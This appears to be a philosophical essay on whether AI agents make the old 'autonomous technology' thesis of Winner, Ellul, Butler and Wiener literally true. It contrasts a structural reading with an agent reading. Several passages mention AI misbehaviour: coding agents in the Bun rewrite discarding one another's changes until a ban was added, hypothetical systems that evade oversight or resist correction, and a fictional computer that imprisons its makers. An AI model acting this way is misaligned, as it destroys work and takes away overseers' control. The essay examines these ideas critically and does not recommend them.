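# Does agentic AI make the claim that technology is autonomous literally true?

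## What did earlier critics mean by calling technology autonomous?

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology has slipped out of human control and follows its own course. Writers have put the idea forward since the early nineteenth century, mostly with factories, bureaucracies and weapons programmes in mind. Karl Marx, for example, called the factory of his day a mechanical monster. None of the machines involved had aims or made plans. People now say something similar about AI agents, software that takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out. The old claim about industrial society has begun to sound like a plain description of a product, but it isn't obvious how much the two claims share beyond their wording.

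Most later discussion of autonomous technology starts from the definition that the American political theorist Langdon Winner gave in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner used the phrase as a general label for all views on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". The thesis is that technology is in some real sense out of human control and sets its own course.

Winner thought the idea that technology is autonomous was "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, but was struck that sober people held it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg observed that science had made some states so strong that others had to take it up too, and concluded that the process had gone beyond human control. René Dubos, a biologist, wrote that technology could not escape control in theory but in practice was on "an essentially independent course". Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered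 runaway technology as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes. Winner rejected the excuse but found it interesting that Speer's readers could make sense of it.

### Technique and the technological system

Winner took the idea most directly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose *La technique* was published in 1954 and appeared in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. Ellul wrote there that technique had become autonomous and had "fashioned an omnivorous world which obeys its own laws".

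The subject of that sentence is technique, which is much broader than machinery. Ellul's definition, which Winner quotes, covers the "totality of methods rationally arrived at" in every part of life, provided they are as efficient as their time allows. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, separates three components: physical technologies, formal organisations such as bureaucracies, and the goal-oriented thinking that goes with both. A lathe, a tax office's filing rules and an advertising campaign all belong to technique. According to Elwell, the American publisher changed the book's title because the French word translates badly, but the term still confused English-speaking readers. Ellul (1980), in *The Technological System*, complained about French intellectuals who copied English usage and said "technology", which strictly means the study of technique,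 when they meant technique itself.

The claim that technology is autonomous requires Ellul's wide definition of "technique", which critics have called hopelessly broad. Winner disagreed, arguing that the English word "technology" had become just as broad. In 1909 Webster's dictionary defined it as industrial science, the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961 the entry covered the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture, and ordinary speakers were already using the word for organisations and methods as well. For closer analysis, Winner used four narrower terms: "apparatus" for physical devices; "organisation" for factories, armies and offices; "network" for large systems that link people and apparatus over long distances; and "technique", in a narrower sense than Ellul's, for skills and procedures.

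It also needs the idea of a technological system, meaning the connected whole of machines, methods, organisations and the people who run them. An electricity supply is a fair example of a part of it. It consists of turbines and cables, but also of tariff rules, dispatchers, engineering standards and firms. People are among the components, which makes the thesis stranger than it first looks. Someone who calls such a whole autonomous has to explain how a thing made partly of human decisions can be out of human control. (Ellul had an explanation, which turns on how techniques depend on one another.)

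### Why the word is "autonomy"

Winner found "autonomous" more expressive than the simpler "uncontrolled" because autonomy is at heart a moral and political idea that joins freedom with control. An autonomous person or state governs itself and takes no orders from outside. In the strict sense that the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the word, a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives to itself. The opposite is heteronomy, in which outside laws rule the will. For Kant, these were the deterministic laws of nature.

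Winner applied the contrast to technology. If technology is autonomous rather than heteronomous, no external law governs it. That external law would seem to be human will, since people make technical things to get what they want. Calling technology autonomous therefore denies that human will governs it, which reverses the expected relation of subject and object. Winner quotes Ellul's conclusion that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy," meaning that one side can gain freedom only by the other losing it.

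The inference shows only that human will does not rule technology. Human will doesn't rule the weather either, yet the weather doesn't legislate for itself. Autonomy in Kant's sense, or self-legislation, also requires a will that is the source of its own law. Winner's definition requires only the absence of human rule, which is why it can cover a motorway network. Ellul's one-for-one exchange looks too quick for the same reason, since people can lose control of a process without the process gaining any.

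### The assumptions under attack

Losing control of technology surprises only people who expected to control it. Winner traced this expectation to a long Western habit of picturing tools as slaves and their users as masters. Francis Bacon, the early advocate of experimental science, extended the picture to all of nature, and ranked the ambition to establish human dominion over the universe above that of conquering other countries. Winner found that this picture rested on three ordinary and reasonable assumptions, which believers in autonomous technology had come to doubt.

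One is that people know best what they themselves have made. Makers know how to take a thing apart because they put it together, and Aristotle added that a master of a craft knows why it works, while a person with only experience knows that it does. Winner objected that knowledge is specialised. Each expert understands a small segment, most people cannot repair the machines they rely on, and hardly anyone can survey the whole. This is probably the weakest of the doubts, because it shows that no individual knows everything about the technology around them, but a society could still divide that knowledge among its experts. Winner admitted that the question "How thoroughly do people know their own technology?" was ambiguous, and answered it for individuals.

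Winner also challenged the assumption that people control what they make, which seems reasonable because designers build control in and a tool usually has a purpose before it exists. His evidence came mostly from the scale of weapons systems, motorways, and power and communications networks that "appear to expand by some inherent momentum", and from a stream of innovations with consequences that nobody intended. The people in charge of large technologies had noticed the difficulty too, and turned to cybernetics, the science of control and feedback. They then needed another layer of sophisticated technology to coordinate the networks already in use. This is good evidence that large systems are hard to control, but weaker evidence that they expand by themselves, because "appear" leaves open whether people such as generals or contractors were expanding them.

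The remaining assumption is that technology is neutral, so that benefit or harm depends on the user. Winner replied that technologies promote some ends and shut out others, and asked who would call industrial machinery neutral towards the ideals of medieval society. The largest technologies could also fail at the job they existed for. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, commanded enormous technical systems and found that they could not win the war. Winner called such systems "tools without handles". But a technology can favour some ends and still be fully under its owners' control, as a prison wall is. The argument for autonomy needs the further claim that the people in charge end up following the system's requirements in place of their own purposes. Winner did make this claim, and his argument depends mainly on it.

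### Three complaints under one label

Writers who agreed that technology was out of control often had different complaints, which Winner sorted roughly into three groups. The first concerns runaway change, in which an expanding scientific technology transforms the human world and absorbs more and more of it. The second concerns particular large systems that seem to run themselves and generate their own growth, with no one able to intervene. The third concerns individuals dwarfed by a complex apparatus that they must use to survive.

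These cases differ in who has lost control. If technological change as a whole is out of control, governments are as helpless as anyone else. If a weapons programme extends itself, its nominal managers are helpless, but a legislature might still cut off its funding. A clerk, however, can feel dwarfed by a system that a board of directors fully controls, and calling that system "autonomous" is a mistake about who is in charge.

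Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, made a version of this objection in *Pentagon Capitalism*. Melman wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of a Frankenstein weapons system distracts from the top decision-makers and makes it harder to do anything about them. In *Utopia and Its Enemies*, George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and turn their makers into servants, and attributed it to fear and hatred of the machine. Winner conceded a good deal to both, admitting that the approach was one-sided and that ideas of this kind had sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. Winner defended it on the grounds that the usual ways of talking about politics and technology left out some significant questions.

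In 1977 the view Kateb criticized was easy to dismiss, at least as a literal forecast. That does not settle how literally the critics themselves meant it.

### What an AI agent does

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that masters would need no slaves if each instrument could do its own work "at the word of command or by intelligent anticipation", like a shuttle that wove by itself. Winner thought computer programs had already made this possible. AI agents fit the description much better than anything from the 1970s.

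An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools, with little human direction in between. Definitions differ, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not choose among them, but it does set criteria for the 30 products it documents. A product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It had to pursue a high-level objective, such as "make money", by breaking it into subgoals, which in practice meant using tools at least three times on its own. It needed write access to a computer, so that it could change something as well as converse. It also had to handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

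Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives a clear example of such work. Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Bun had been having. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the job in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Some copies wrote code while others, at least two for each writer, looked only for reasons the code was wrong. Bun's existing tests then checked the result. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the story, but there is outside evidence for the outcome. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and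 found signs that it was already running on a preview of the new version.

The agents had some autonomy, since they needed no one to tell them how to translate a given file, but human will was still the external law, in Winner's sense. Sumner chose the goal, spent about three hours working out with Claude how to map one language onto the other, tried the method on three files first, and monitored the work for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to interfere with one another by running commands that set aside or discarded changes in their shared copy of the code. Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the instructions, and the work resumed.

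Engineers mostly use "autonomy" in this modest way. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools available to agents, defines it as the ability to fulfil tasks without external direction such as follow-up prompts, and says it depends on how someone has configured the system. Staufer and colleagues specify in a footnote that they mean automation with no human in the loop, "rather than independent volition". This can be called operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a somewhat stricter definition in their standard AI textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), where an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. But their definition concerns where the agent's knowledge comes from, so an agent could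 meet it in full while working towards a goal that someone else set.

### The structural reading and the agent reading

The thesis can therefore mean two things. On the structural reading, people lose control of technology through competition, dependence and complexity, whether or not any machine has aims. Heisenberg described an example in which each state had to take up science because others had grown strong by it.

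On the agent reading, technology escapes control because some technical system has aims of its own and acts on them. Kateb scoffed at this idea. It would be true of an AI agent that pursued a goal its makers had not given it and worked around their attempts to stop it.

Current writing on AI risk contains a similar division. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, classes "loss of control" as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and "risks to human autonomy" as a systemic risk, alongside effects on the labour market. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this could happen if the systems became able to evade oversight and execute long-term plans. This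 is close to the agent reading and is meant literally.

It is unclear how the two readings relate. A disobedient agent might be another product of the structural process, if competition drives firms to release systems they cannot yet control. It might equally be something new that fits Winner's definition only because the definition is broad enough to include almost anything, from motorways to ministries. Or obedient agents may matter more, since a firm that hands its work to software like Sumner's can come to depend on it even if no machine ever disobeys.

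## Did they mean it literally?

Ellul wrote that "technique pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". Two distinctions apply to sentences like these. A writer can mean a claim literally, as something to defend without the imagery, or figuratively, as a picture of something else. The claim itself can also follow either the agent reading or the structural reading. Treating such sentences as figures of speech that have come true, now that some software does pursue things, confuses the two distinctions.

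Someone who says that the dog has run off is speaking literally about an agent, but "the car hates cold mornings" only treats the car as if it were one. People also talk about structures both literally and figuratively. A manager who wrote a company policy and then blames it for a decision is crediting it with an independence it doesn't have. But a traffic jam really can move backwards along a motorway while every driver in it moves forwards. No driver chose the jam's course, and the jam has no desires. Discussions of autonomous technology tend to leave out cases like this, in which a system literally goes its own way without being an agent.

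### Stories about living machines

Winner took up the question in a section called "Autonomy and Animism", beginning with fiction. Writers and film-makers had usually presented autonomous technology as a living machine or man-made creature that acquires consciousness and a will and then rebels. Winner called this technological animism. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, for instance, a giant computer that runs the American and Soviet defence systems lets its makers plot against it for a while, then tells them their efforts amused it and has them locked up.

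Winner took more seriously the stories in which the machine's life comes from people. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's "The Artist of the Beautiful", the inventor Owen Warland makes a mechanical butterfly so perfect that a young woman asks whether it is alive or whether he created it. He answers that both are true, because it "has absorbed my own being into itself". In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, technicians record the movements of Rudy Hertz, a machinist, and a computer takes over his job. Hertz is proud that they picked him out of thousands. Later, in a tavern, he puts a coin in a player piano, watches the keys go up and down, and says that you can almost see a ghost sitting there. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a whole civilisation lives underground and relies on a Machine for everything. Its people have shrunk in mind and body. One of them, Kuno, crawls up to the surface, finds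 that he can breathe there, and comes back to tell the others that the Machine develops, "but not on our lines".

Winner argued that the strange life in the apparatus is human life transferred into it. In his account, people put their own abilities to move, work and think into devices, and then meet those abilities as something foreign. He called the idea that a machine might come to life by itself "the mistake of vulgar science fiction films". He also noticed that many of these writers assumed something like a law of conservation, in which people lose whatever vitality the machine gains.

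The transfer is almost literal in Hertz's case, since the tape holds his movements. The conservation law is more doubtful. Hertz loses his job to the recording, but he could still work a lathe. Forster's people are weak because they have stopped using their bodies, not because their strength went into the Machine. Winner's account also explains only where a machine's abilities come from, not what the machine will do with them. AI models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they are a purer case of transferred human ability than anything in Vonnegut, but they could still act in ways that neither the writers nor the developers wanted.

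### Technique as the subject of a verb

Ellul was writing sociology, so he was expected to defend his claims in a way that a novelist who imagines a living machine is not. Critics accused him of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing that acts. Winner replied that social scientists do the same with "society", "family" and "bureaucracy", and that it is hard to see how they could avoid it, since nobody can keep everything under discussion in view at once. Readers notice it in Ellul because they aren't used to seeing "technique" used this way.

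This is a fair defence of the noun, but a weaker defence of the verbs that Ellul attached to it. "The family moved to Leeds" is harmless because anyone can find out who packed the boxes. Ellul's claim that technique requires predictability needs a similar account of who demands it, from whom, and what happens to people who refuse. "Technique" is shorthand only where he gave such an account, and otherwise it takes the place of an explanation.

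Critics also complained that Ellul gave technique human traits, and Winner thought they had identified Ellul's main thesis. Winner argued that Ellul's technique is so human because people have become so technical. They have invested their lives in methods, machines and organisations, and must now move in step with them "or both will perish". Technique is also described as a subject that senses, thinks and decides, which Winner called a metaphor and took to stand for arguments like this one.

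Ellul rejected the idea of a rebellious machine. He discussed it in *The Technological System*, published in French in 1977, in a passage on feedback just before his chapter on autonomy. A system can correct itself only if it receives information about its effects. Ellul thought the technological system received plenty of data on its own workings and none from outside. Only people could supply the missing information, but they were already part of the system. He located the conflict there, and dismissed as "stupid images" the notion of "a rivalry between the robot computer and man dispossessed of his brain". He thought even the ambition to master technology was strictly meaningless.

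The next chapter opens with technology that "maps its own route" and that one must regard as an "organism" tending towards self-determination. Ellul put "organism" in quotation marks, and he had just rejected the robot, so he can hardly have meant a living thing. He then wrote that the technological system admits no law but its own, and added that it is "embodied, of course, in the technicians". As an example of technology enduring no restraint, he cited a 1963 statement by L. Sedov, who chaired a Soviet commission on space research and declared that no difficulty or objection could halt it. The refusal in this example comes from a person, but Ellul's point seems to be that anyone in Sedov's position would have said much the same, which is a literal claim about a structure.

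### Can the language be translated?

Readers of Ellul still disagree about how much of his meaning depends on his odd grammar. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, uses Ellul to argue that technology is already out of control, but says that Ellul "does not literally mean that technique has its own independent existence". On this reading, technique exists only in what people and machines do. Heystee therefore tries to "de-hypostasize" Ellul, or stop treating technique as a separate being, by writing about people performing technical operations instead of technique doing something. This is partly to put the argument in terms familiar to writers on AI risk, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Heystee admits that the translation sometimes fails, especially in discussing autonomy.

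Nordenhaug (2024), in *Technological Agency and Dialectical Freedom*, thinks that translating Ellul in this way destroys the point, and insists that "Ellul means to mean what he says." Modern people like to say that "we" make history, choose our institutions and decide what to do with our inventions. Ellul deliberately used the same verbs with "it" as the subject. Turning every "it" back into people making decisions assumes the view that Ellul was attacking.

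Nordenhaug adds that no collective "we" can hold together without technical means. A national electorate, for example, could hardly exist without registers, ballots and some way of spreading news. He finds the same difficulty in the work of Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher and critic of Ellul. Verbeek asks whether "we" should accept technology's influence or bring it under democratic control, but also holds that people have no position outside technology from which to decide.

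Heystee and Nordenhaug disagree less than they seem to, because neither believes that technique is a separate being. Nordenhaug compares it to an idol, which is an inert lump of stone to outsiders and a living power to its worshippers, and all of that power comes from the worship. They differ over whether restating claims about technique as claims about people leaves something out. A careless restatement does. "People make their surroundings predictable" sounds like a free choice, but "People make their surroundings predictable because their methods fail otherwise, and they can no longer live without the methods" keeps the compulsion without making technique the subject. It looks possible to restate most of what Ellul says this way, though the result is long-winded.

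Nordenhaug's own conclusion is harder to accept. He holds that technique is autonomous "just as long as humans suppose that they are", so it would become inert once people gave up their faith in collective human power. But Heisenberg's states were under pressure from one another, and a state with no illusions about its own autonomy would have faced the same pressure.

### Autonomy without a will

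If Ellul's claim is literal and concerns a structure, someone should be able to state it without personifying technology. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, attempts this using the work of Luhmann, a German sociologist who described modern society as a set of systems, such as law and the economy, each of which deals with the world in its own terms. He called such a system autopoietic, or self-producing, because it generates each new operation from its own earlier operations and cannot import any from outside. A court is a rough example. Judges decide cases by reference to statutes and earlier decisions, and their decisions then become material for later ones. A litigant's anger may affect the judge, but it doesn't count as law. The legal system needs people to run, but Luhmann placed human beings outside it, in its environment, and nobody supposes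 that the system itself has a mind.

Luhmann placed technology in society's environment, together with nature, rather than among these systems. Lovasz uses Ellul to extend the theory to technology, defining autonomy as the "self-determinative capability of a selectively closed system". Such a system has to sort the world by a distinction of its own, as the law does with legal and illegal. For technology, Lovasz adopts André Reichel's proposal that the distinction is between working and failing. On this account, technology can be autonomous without being alive, conscious or intelligent.

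Reichel answers the objection that engineers give machines their objectives from outside by arguing that engineers can only "irritate" technology, Luhmann's term for provoking a system to respond in its own terms. In Lovasz's example of such a response, industrial farming creates a risk of pandemics and people propose laboratory-grown meat as the remedy, so a problem caused by one technology creates a demand for another.

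Lovasz separates a moderate version of the thesis from a strong one. In the moderate version, technology operates by its own distinction, while science, education and individual minds keep theirs and respond to technology in their own ways. In the strong version, which Lovasz attributes to Ellul, technology is sovereign and overrides them all. One of Lovasz's footnotes contains good evidence against the strong version. Governments banned two effective weapons, poison gas in warfare in 1925 and anti-personnel mines in 1997, and most had kept to those agreements when Lovasz wrote.

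The moderate version has a problem too, because what counts as working depends on a person's purpose. A mine works if it maims somebody, and a pump works if it moves water. The distinction between working and not working is supposed to make technology independent of human aims, but it seems to depend on them. Lovasz's definition is also broad enough to include law and the economy, so technology would be autonomous only in the way that much of modern society is. Still, the idea that a system could set its own course in this sense without wanting to is coherent.

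The philosopher David Roden reaches a similar conclusion more simply. In *In and Out of Control*, he credits Ellul with a naturalistic theory, one that describes the actual conditions under which technique pushes other values aside, but he thinks Ellul made the whole too unified. In a passage that Lovasz quotes, Roden writes that "modern technology is not in control of anything", but that there are good reasons to think it is out of control, because people can repeat techniques in ways that alter the system. This view keeps the loss of control but drops the idea that technology rules, and it is probably the most defensible form of the literal claim about structure.

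### Butler and Wiener

Two well-known writers did talk about machines that would think. One was the English writer Samuel Butler, whose letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863 under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals. He wrote that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that machines would eventually keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and argued that if readers thought this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun.

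Butler's future rulers are strange agents. They have no ambition, and each enjoys the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants". They don't have to do anything to take over. Butler replaced natural selection with usefulness to people. People develop the machines that serve them, and spend more and more of their lives looking after those machines. Most of the letter is about people's dependence on machines, and would hold just as well if the machines never thought.

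It is also unclear how seriously Butler meant it. He reworked the letter into the chapters on machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Some reviewers thought these chapters were meant to make Darwin look absurd, which Butler denied in the preface to the second edition. But he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", and hinted that their natural target was a different book, which he wouldn't name. If he made the analogy between machines and species specious on purpose, he was not predicting anything.

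Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics* (1948), certainly meant it literally. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an essay, *The Machine Age*, but did not run it. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in the institute's archives in December 2012. In a passage that Heystee quotes, Wiener warned that machines able to learn from experience might defy people, and that "the genii in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle". He saw no reason to expect them to be well disposed towards humanity. "Willingly" and "well disposed" are words for an agent, and nothing suggests that he meant them figuratively.

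Wiener (1960) gave his reasons more fully in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. He set out to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay open to human interference. People had used this belief to dismiss Butler. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had involved only power, whereas the newer ones had "a certain degree of thinking and communication".

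His main evidence was a program that played draughts. The simplest draughts program scores each possible move, using fixed numerical weights for such things as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its earlier games, works out which weights would have fitted the games that were won, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a man hidden inside, partly because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would always win. There was a man inside, but a machine that learns can lose at first and then improve, so losing doesn't show that a person is in control.

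Wiener concluded that learning machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. For draughts this is an overstatement. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves, but could still switch the machine off, and its goal was still to win at draughts. Wiener's better argument is that people control things by watching the effects of what they do and correcting them, and a machine may act too fast for that. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't feel where their limbs are and so falls over. An off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending.

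The bottle factory and the war machine have no aims of their own. They pursue goals that people specified badly. Wiener based his claim about agents on a different comparison, with slavery. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up controlling their less intelligent Roman masters. The comparison is suggestive but weak as proof, because a Greek captive had wishes before he had a master, and Wiener didn't explain why a machine that people had built from scratch would have any.

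### From metaphorical to literal?

With the writers in place, the two distinctions give a table of four cells. Butler appears three times, which is about right for him.

| | Agent, with aims that it acts on | Structure, with no aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | Wiener; Butler, taken at his word | Ellul; Heystee; Nordenhaug; Lovasz; Roden; Winner, in some cases; Butler on dependence |
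| **Figurative** | Hawthorne, Forster and Vonnegut; Butler, if the analogy was a parody | Marx, whose factory monster still has a master |

Winner is the hardest to classify as literal or figurative. When asked whether technology was really out of control, he said that one could reasonably answer only case by case, and he described autonomous technology as the question of human autonomy seen in a different light. He was plainly figurative when he wrote of life in the machine, but at least sometimes literal when he wrote that large systems force their managers to meet the systems' requirements.

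The left-hand column is well described by saying that AI agents have turned autonomous technology from a metaphor into a literal claim. Forster's Machine was an image of dependence, and an AI system that formed its own aims and resisted correction would be an actual case of what the image shows. The description is slightly off for Wiener, because he already meant the claim literally in 1949 and it is the machines that have changed since then.

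Ellul already meant his claim literally, but it was about the wider arrangement of firms, states, experts and machines, which he thought follows a course that none of them chose. A disobedient AI agent would be evidence for Wiener's prediction, but it wouldn't settle whether Ellul was right about that arrangement. Since he didn't attribute its course to a robot, he needed to explain how people who each act for their own reasons can produce a direction that nobody can change.

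## How can technology escape control when no machine has aims?

Ellul's explanation assumes only that people prefer better methods to worse ones and have rivals. He built it from two ideas, automatism and self-augmentation, and Winner added a third, the technological imperative. These make up the older case for the structural reading. Writers on AI have since made a similar case about companies run by software.

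### The most efficient method wins

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul began his account of automatism with people who already think technically. Once they have measured the available methods and found one plainly the most efficient, he thought, they have no choice left. In his view, the result is as fixed as the fact that four is greater than three. The person who approves the winning method is only "a device for recording effects and results", and Ellul remarked that a machine could do the same job.

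Ellul argued that people who would prefer not to decide things by efficiency have two options. They can keep to their traditional, personal or moral methods and lose to a rival who uses the efficient one, or they can adopt the efficient method and perhaps win, but give up the freedom they wanted to protect. His harshest example is propaganda. He held that a country under attack from it gains nothing by appealing to culture or religion, or by educating its people, and has to produce propaganda of its own. Elwell gives a milder example from the United States, where nursing homes, hospices and home health care have gradually replaced the care that families and neighbours gave to old people. No rival forced these families to change the way a propagandist forces a government to, so this example is better evidence that the pattern is common than that anyone is compelled to follow it.

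The comparison with three and four works only if everyone uses the same scale. A hospital could rank two operations by survival, cost or length of stay, and get a different winner each time. Ellul's own example of industrial plants has this problem. Firms had concentrated production in huge plants and then tried to spread it out again because, he said, the big plants had proved less efficient from another point of view. Somebody has to choose which point of view to use, because that can't be settled by calculation.

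Rivals can impose a scale, however. A mill owner might prefer to judge looms by how pleasant they are to work at, but still has to sell cloth at the price other mills charge. Ellul's argument therefore depends mostly on competition, and it should be weakest where competition is weak.

Ellul knew that owners sometimes resisted better methods. Companies bought the patents on new machines to keep the machines out of use, and in 1933 the buyers of England's largest glass factory destroyed it. Ellul thought this resistance couldn't last. He accepted the Marxist prediction that technical progress would eventually crush capitalism, and reported the Soviet boast that a communist economy adopted every technical advance. But the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and capitalism is still here. Owners with enough market power can apparently hold out against a better method for much longer than Ellul expected.

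### Each technique calls forth others

Automatism explains how people choose among existing methods. To explain how new methods arise, Ellul used the term self-augmentation, meaning that techniques multiply with almost no decisive action by any one person.

Some new techniques come from the huge number of people looking for small improvements. Factory workers put ideas in a suggestion box, and thousands of teachers adjust how they teach, but nobody plans the combined result. Once enough small results have accumulated, any qualified person can take the next large step. Ellul wrote that "literally anyone can do the job" with the right training. His evidence was that people often make the same discovery at the same time. By 1939, he said, atomic research had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. Winner also cites the anthropologist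 A. L. Kroeber, who collected similar cases and held that if neither Alexander Graham Bell nor Elisha Gray had produced a telephone in 1876, someone else would have within a year or two.

Techniques also combine. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. Military planners devised operational research, the mathematical study of decisions, for certain military problems, and other people soon applied it to decisions of all kinds. Ellul summed this up in two laws. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically because a larger stock of techniques allows more combinations. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the stock more than quadruples the pairs. Most pairs are presumably useless, though, so these figures are a better guide to how much there is to try than to how much will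 work.

Finally, techniques create problems that call for more techniques. Ellul's example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit. It makes housework easier, but the waste pollutes the rivers, so towns have to purify the water before anyone can drink it. The bacteria that break down the waste need a great deal of oxygen, so someone has to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but nobody chose the whole sequence by buying a disposal unit. Ellul went too far in saying that only technique can solve such problems, since a town could also ban the units. Elwell makes the more careful claim that organisations rarely consider giving up or restricting a harmful technology.

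Winner restated self-augmentation as a conditional argument. Rapid growth will follow if people everywhere are willing to seek out and use new techniques, every technical field has an organised body of researchers, and there are existing techniques to build on. This version is easier to test. Hero of Alexandria had a primitive steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails, which are the basic elements of a railway. The steam engine remained a toy, and theatres used the cart to wheel gods onto the stage. The techniques existed, but hardly anyone was interested in putting them to work. Ellul was therefore wrong to write that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative", because Winner's first condition is about what people want.

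Winner also criticised Ellul for treating science and technique as the same thing, and for describing discovery as steady accumulation when historians of science find conflict and abrupt changes of direction. But Winner thought that some of the people involved had recognised what Ellul was describing. In 1945 the Allies were holding Heisenberg and several other German physicists when news came of the bombing of Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, was so shaken that the others feared he would hurt himself. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, because "the individual is replaceable" in science as in history. Without Hahn, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found fission a few years later.

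This was a convenient argument for Heisenberg, who had worked in atomic physics for 25 years. It also ignores how much later someone else might have made Hahn's discovery. Hahn made it at the end of 1938, and a few years later would probably have been too late for anyone to build a bomb during the war.

### The means to the means

Winner's own contribution concerns what happens after people adopt a technique. He defined the technological imperative by saying that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments", and added that this had nothing to do with any "occult force". A car is useless without roads, fuel and people who can repair it, so a society that wants cars must supply what Winner called "the entire set of means to the means".

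He took his main example from the historian David Landes. The machines of the early textile industry needed power, which meant steam engines and coal. Both the machines and the engines were made of iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam power then allowed factory cities to grow up, and their mills, water pipes and sewers used still more iron. To move all these goods, people built railways and steamships, which also burned coal and were made of iron. A requirement can also turn something ordinary into a scarce resource, as happened with human hearts once surgeons learned to transplant them.

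People make the first choice in such a chain freely, but they often can't see the later ones coming. Winner compared it to having a child. The order can even be reversed, as when a government that wants modern industry rebuilds its country's institutions before the industry arrives. And the longer people rely on a technology, the harder it becomes to question what it needs. In a society that depends on electricity for most things, someone who opposes every new power station sounds unreasonable or worse. (People may eventually adjust their aims to suit the equipment, which Winner called reverse adaptation.)

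Winner's imperative, however, applies only to people who want a certain result and have chosen a certain means of getting it. Kant called such rules hypothetical imperatives. They are a poor model for self-legislation, because they take all their force from an end that somebody already has. People can in principle escape by giving up the end or finding another means. They are held back by what they would lose, which tends to grow with every road and power station they add. The imperative therefore varies in strength. A town that had just installed its first electric street lamps could have gone back to gas with little trouble, while a modern city that lost its electricity would soon have people dying in its hospitals.

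### Has it already happened?

Nick Bostrom and the non-profit Center for AI Safety have warned that a future AI system might get out of control. Heystee replies that technology is already out of control, meaning that it acts against human interests or purposes and that there is no obvious way to make it serve them again.

On this view, the warnings are wrong in several ways. Bostrom discusses how people might confine a dangerous machine, but the drive for efficiency runs through the whole of society, so there is no particular machine to confine or switch off. Bostrom and the Center also assume people can steer AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers, but Heystee thinks developers mostly respond to problems that earlier techniques created, and that calls for a pause will have little effect. Most importantly, the warnings place the loss of control in the future, which implies that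 people are in control now.

Heystee does not call technology "rogue", because a rogue machine would work against people, and people in a technological society mostly cooperate. Their education prepares them to cooperate, and they believe they are using efficient methods for their own purposes.

This cooperation is a problem for the argument. Anyone who claims that society acts against human purposes has to say what those purposes are, and Heystee also holds that technique has shaped them. If people's present wishes don't count, the argument needs another standard, which Heystee doesn't supply.

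Heystee's main historical example is also doubtful. Following Ellul, Heystee says that society could not have had nuclear energy without first going through the atomic bomb. But the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. The reactor was part of the bomb project because of the war, not because of any technical need to build the bomb first.

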